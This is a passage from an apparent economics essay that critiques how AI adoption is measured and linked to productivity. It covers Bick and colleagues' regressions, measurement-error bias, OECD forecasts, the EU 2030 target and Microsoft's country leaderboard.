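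In the last step, Bick and colleagues treat differences in time saved as differences in output per hour, which puts the American gain 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points above the European ones. That is reasonable if workers fill the saved time with other work or go home early. But if an accountant finishes a report two hours sooner and spends those hours at her desk reading the news, her output per hour hasn't changed.

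Sadun (2026) points out in *Discussion of Mind the Gap* that time savings also leave out tasks nobody would have attempted without AI. She adds that firms may first have to spend time experimenting and reorganizing, so productivity could dip before it rises.

### AI use and industry growth

Bick and colleagues also looked for signs of AI in national productivity statistics. For industries such as construction and retail in 29 European countries, they estimated

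growth in output per worker = β × share of firms using AI + country effect + industry effect + error

The country effect absorbs whatever helped or hurt all of a country's industries, and the industry effect absorbs whatever happened to one industry across Europe. The slope β measures whether industries that used AI unusually often for their country and sector also grew unusually fast. For Danish retail, both AI use and growth are measured relative to Denmark's other industries and to retail elsewhere in Europe.

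| Period of growth | Total extra growth per 10 points more AI use | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | 0.4 to 1.0 points | No |
| 2019–2024 | 2.4 to 5.0 points | Not when utilities are left out |
| 2022–2024 | 2.2 to 5.2 points | Yes |

The first period is a placebo test. Recent AI can't have caused growth before 2020, so a strong link in those years would have meant that the industries now using AI were already growing faster. The weak link is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a cause that appeared later. Retailers that moved online during the pandemic, for example, may have grown faster and then bought AI tools.

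Timing is another reason for caution, because the adoption rates are from early 2025, after the growth they are supposed to explain. Only 8% of EU firms used AI in both 2021 and 2023. A parallel test on jobs was less reassuring, since its main version found that industries with high AI use in 2025 had already added jobs faster between 2015 and 2019. This link lost significance when Bick and colleagues dropped outliers or utilities. They stress that they haven't shown that AI caused the growth.

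The researchers had no comparable industry figures on AI adoption by US firms, so they used the share of workers using AI and compared each industry's growth with its own earlier trend. An extra 10 percentage points of worker adoption was associated with 3.7 points of extra growth between 2019 and 2025. They applied this relationship to the 11-point gap in adoption between American and European workers and estimated 4.1 points of extra American growth.

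Bick and colleagues' own time-savings estimates imply a much smaller effect, since the American saving of 2.3% is only 0.9 points above the European average of 1.4%. They describe the two kinds of evidence as broadly consistent, but the other estimate is more than four times as large. Some of the difference may be real gains not captured in time savings. It seems more likely that high AI use is partly a sign of other strengths, such as skilled staff and earlier investment in software.

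Firm-level data support that reading. Calvino and colleagues found that firms using AI were more productive than other firms, by 7.7% in France and 31% in Belgium. Once they allowed for skills and other digital technology, the advantage remained significant in only two of ten countries. Their data mostly predate generative AI, so the advantage may have grown since.

### What errors do to the slope

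Random errors in adoption rates make the estimated slope too small. The industries with the highest measured rates are partly those whose errors happened to be positive, so their growth looks unimpressive for such high rates. In a regression with one explanatory variable,

estimated slope = true slope × reliability ratio

where the reliability ratio is the variance of the true rates divided by the variance of the measured rates. If the ratio is 0.7 and 10 points of real adoption go with 5 points of growth, the regression will show 3.5.

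A reliability ratio of about 0.7 may be realistic. If two equally noisy surveys measure the same thing and their errors are unrelated, the correlation between the surveys equals the reliability ratio. Worker and firm adoption rates have a correlation of 0.73 across 33 European countries, though they don't measure quite the same thing.

Country and industry effects can make the problem worse because they remove much of the true variation but leave most of the random error. Suppose the true rates have a variance of 70 and the errors 30, which gives the ratio of 0.7. If the effects remove 50 of the 70 and none of the error, the ratio falls to 20/50, or 0.4, and the regression will show 2 points of growth instead of 5.

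Dividing the estimated slope by the reliability ratio corrects the shrinkage only if the errors are random. If managers of fast-growing firms are more inclined to report AI use, the slope could already be too large before the correction. The correction would also raise the American slope from 3.7 to 5.3, even further from the slope implied by the time savings.

Whether to correct the slope depends on how it will be used. A forecaster who wants to predict growth from next year's round of the same survey should keep the shrunken slope, because next year's rates will contain the same kind of error. A minister who asks what a real 10-point rise in adoption would achieve needs the corrected slope and evidence that AI causes the growth.

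A narrower definition of AI use instead rescales the slope. In Europe, any-purpose use is on average five times production use. If that ratio held in every industry, 2 to 5 points of growth per 10 points of any-purpose use would become 10 to 25 points per 10 points of production use, with the same firms and growth.

So a slope from one survey can't be applied to another survey's rate. Multiplying the seven-point jump from the new BTOS question by the European slope would predict 1.4 to 3.5 points of extra growth, even though the jump came from a change in the question. The European and American slopes are similar, but this is less reassuring than it looks because one is per 10 points of adoption among firms and the other per 10 points among workers.

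### When a low rate looked like slow diffusion

According to the St. Louis Fed, the early papers that interpreted low BTOS rates as slow diffusion also discussed what the large gap between worker and firm adoption meant for productivity. One possible explanation for the gap was that employees were using chatbots without telling their employers, which Demirer calls "Shadow AI".

Some economists stated the limits of the figures. In *Miracle or Myth*, a May 2025 presentation, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2025) described AI adoption as "still limited" according to official surveys, and noted that the surveys measured regular use in core business functions. With that qualification the statement was fair, and it misleads only if a reader takes it to cover every use of AI by firms.

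Asking the wider question and weighting firms by employment closes much of the gap between firms' and workers' adoption rates, but neither correction changes the speed of diffusion. Even the old rate had nearly tripled in two years, so it was wrong to call diffusion slow when adoption was low but rising fast.

The correction isn't clearly good news for productivity either. Output statistics don't depend on firms' answers to the BTOS, so if more firms were already using AI than economists had thought, the same growth is spread across more adopters, and each has contributed less on average. There are also fewer firms left to adopt it.

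### Testing an OECD forecast

The OECD's forecasts show how much can depend on the starting rate. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, calculate each industry's productivity gain over ten years as

gain = gain per task × share of tasks that AI can speed up × rise in adoption

The gain per task is set at 30%, based on three experiments. The share of tasks that AI can help with ranges from just over 30% to 60% across countries if AI gets somewhat better software. With a share of one half, every 10-percentage-point rise in adoption adds 1.5% to productivity (0.30 × 0.5 × 0.10). A model of world trade then converts the industry gains into national income. In the central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in income per person in OECD countries.

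The adoption forecast starts from the share of firms that used AI in core business functions in 2024 and extends it along a logistic curve with a ceiling of 80%. In the fast scenario, adoption rises by 57 percentage points from 6% in the US, and by 28 points from 1% in Chile. A growth rate of 0.38 a year reproduces both figures. A rate of 0.20 brings US adoption to about 30%, roughly the level in the slow scenario. We can use these two rates to estimate how different starting points would change the forecast.

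| Starting rate | Rise over ten years, fast | Rise over ten years, slow |
|---|---|---|
| US, 6% (used in the forecast) | 57 points | 24 points |
| US, 17% (new BTOS question) | 57 points | 36 points |
| Chile, 1% (used in the forecast) | 28 points | 6 points |
| Chile, 2% | 41 points | 11 points |
| India, 0.04% (low estimate) | 2 points | 0.3 points |
| India, 9.3% (high estimate) | 59 points | 30 points |

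In the fast scenario, nearly tripling the American starting rate doesn't change the gain, because a country that starts higher also gets closer to the ceiling. In the slow scenario, it raises the gain by half. But the 17% includes uses outside core functions, so a careful forecaster would reconsider the ceiling and the gain per task before using it.

The forecast is much more sensitive to the starting rate in countries where that rate is low. Adding one percentage point to Chile's starting rate increases its forecast ten-year rise in adoption by almost half in the fast scenario and nearly doubles it in the slow one. For India, the two starting rates imply productivity gains of 0.3% and 8.9% in the fast scenario, if AI can speed up half of all tasks.

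Filippucci and colleagues disclose that their low figure for India comes from a regression on national characteristics, and that their high figure assumes adoption there is 50% above the American rate, as some surveys by companies and a Japanese ministry suggest. They use the high figure in most of their discussion.

Many of the other starting adoption rates are also predictions. Where official surveys aren't comparable or don't exist, Filippucci and colleagues estimate adoption from income, internet use, research spending, education and data centers. They find that AI will probably widen income gaps between countries, partly because richer countries adopt more of it. European surveys show richer countries ahead, but for Latin America this pattern is a product of the method, which estimates adoption partly from income. The adoption rates strongly affect the forecasts. At US rates, AI would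 add about 0.7 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth even in the countries that gain least, instead of 0.1.

The OECD's earlier forecast for the G7 has a similar weakness. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) forecast that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth in the US and the UK, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan. They had no usable survey data on adoption in the UK or Japan, so they estimated both rates. They call for harmonized data, particularly by industry.

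### The EU's target for 2030

The EU's Digital Decade programme, adopted in 2022, aims for at least 75% of firms to use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030. Using any one of the three is enough, so a furniture maker that rents cloud accounting software counts even if it has never tried AI.

The share of firms using cloud computing, big data or AI can't be used to track AI diffusion. If 60% of firms used cloud computing or big data and 20% used AI, the combined rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on how many firms were in both groups. It could also reach the 75% target without a single new AI user. The target suits a programme for general digitalization, but progress towards it is weak evidence of AI adoption, so AI use needs a separate figure.

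Eurostat's separate rate for AI is reliable enough for some policy uses. It comes from a large annual survey with a common list of technologies, and the differences between countries are far too big to be sampling error. The EU average is 20%, and national rates range from 42% in Denmark to 5.2% in Romania, according to The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up*, so Romania's government can safely conclude that the country is behind.

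Small differences between countries, however, may reflect which technologies the survey counts. Ipsos' *Making AI Work for the D9+* (2026), a report commissioned by Google on 13 digitally ambitious EU countries, lists Ireland, with a rate of 19.6%, among those that lag the EU average. Adding one technology to Eurostat's list, as happened in 2025, could change a country's rate by more than Ireland's gap from that average.

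The adoption rate would be a poor basis for rewarding governments. A government that gave chatbot licences to 100 small firms could add 100 adopters, while one that helped a single large manufacturer rebuild its production around AI would add one at most. Research cited by Ipsos found that 60% of firms with AI in Spain were still experimenting and only 6% reported significant use. Eurostat's rate also leaves out firms with fewer than 10 employees, which provide almost a third of jobs in the 13 countries.

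Policymakers can also draw opposite conclusions from the same adoption rates, depending on whether they compare percentage points or relative growth. Ipsos reports that small firms are falling further behind large ones in most of the 13 countries. In Poland, AI use rose from 33% to 46% among firms with at least 250 employees and from 4% to 6% among those with 10 to 49. The gap widened from 29 to 40 percentage points, but use grew faster among small firms (50%) than among large ones (39%).

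### Leaderboards and races

Microsoft ranks countries by AI User Share in its National AI Leaderboard. Governments can easily cite these ranks, but other readers will find them hard to interpret. *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reported that the US had "finally started to move up", from 24th to 21st. Those ranks are only about a percentage point apart, far less than the uncertainty in Microsoft's estimates.

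Microsoft replies that no metric is perfect, that this is the strongest measure available across countries, and that it will add other indicators as they mature. It is right about coverage, since many poorer countries have no other figure, and a rough estimate can show that AI use is several times as common in the Emirates as in Pakistan. But being the best available measure doesn't make it precise enough to separate 21st place from 24th. Microsoft could keep the ranking and publish a range of ranks for each country, such as 15th to 30th.

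Sadun concludes that several datasets point to an American lead over Europe in AI adoption, but that its size varies between them. Demirer sees this lead as part of a long pattern, since American shops adopted barcode scanners four to six years before European ones. The evidence can therefore support a claim that Americans use AI more at work than people in the large European countries, but not a precise forecast of how much faster the American economy will grow as a result.

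The evidence doesn't show whether the US or China is ahead in AI adoption. The OECD forecast uses two starting rates for China, one very low and the other 50% above the US rate. A politician could cite the low rate to claim that the US has won, or the high rate to demand emergency spending.

Defenders of imperfect indicators also argue that waiting for better ones has drawbacks. The St. Louis Fed points out that good survey questions about a fast-moving technology are hard to write, and that the Census Bureau's willingness to experiment has given researchers an invaluable view of how firms are responding. Demirer considers adoption figures important in their own right, even before anyone has explained them.

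These replies are convincing when a decision would be the same across the plausible range of rates. In 2025, 75% of large Danish firms and 37% of small ones used AI, so the case for a programme to help small firms try it doesn't depend on whether their true rate is 30% or 45%. The replies are much weaker when a subsidy, a target or a claim of success depends on a difference of two or three percentage points.
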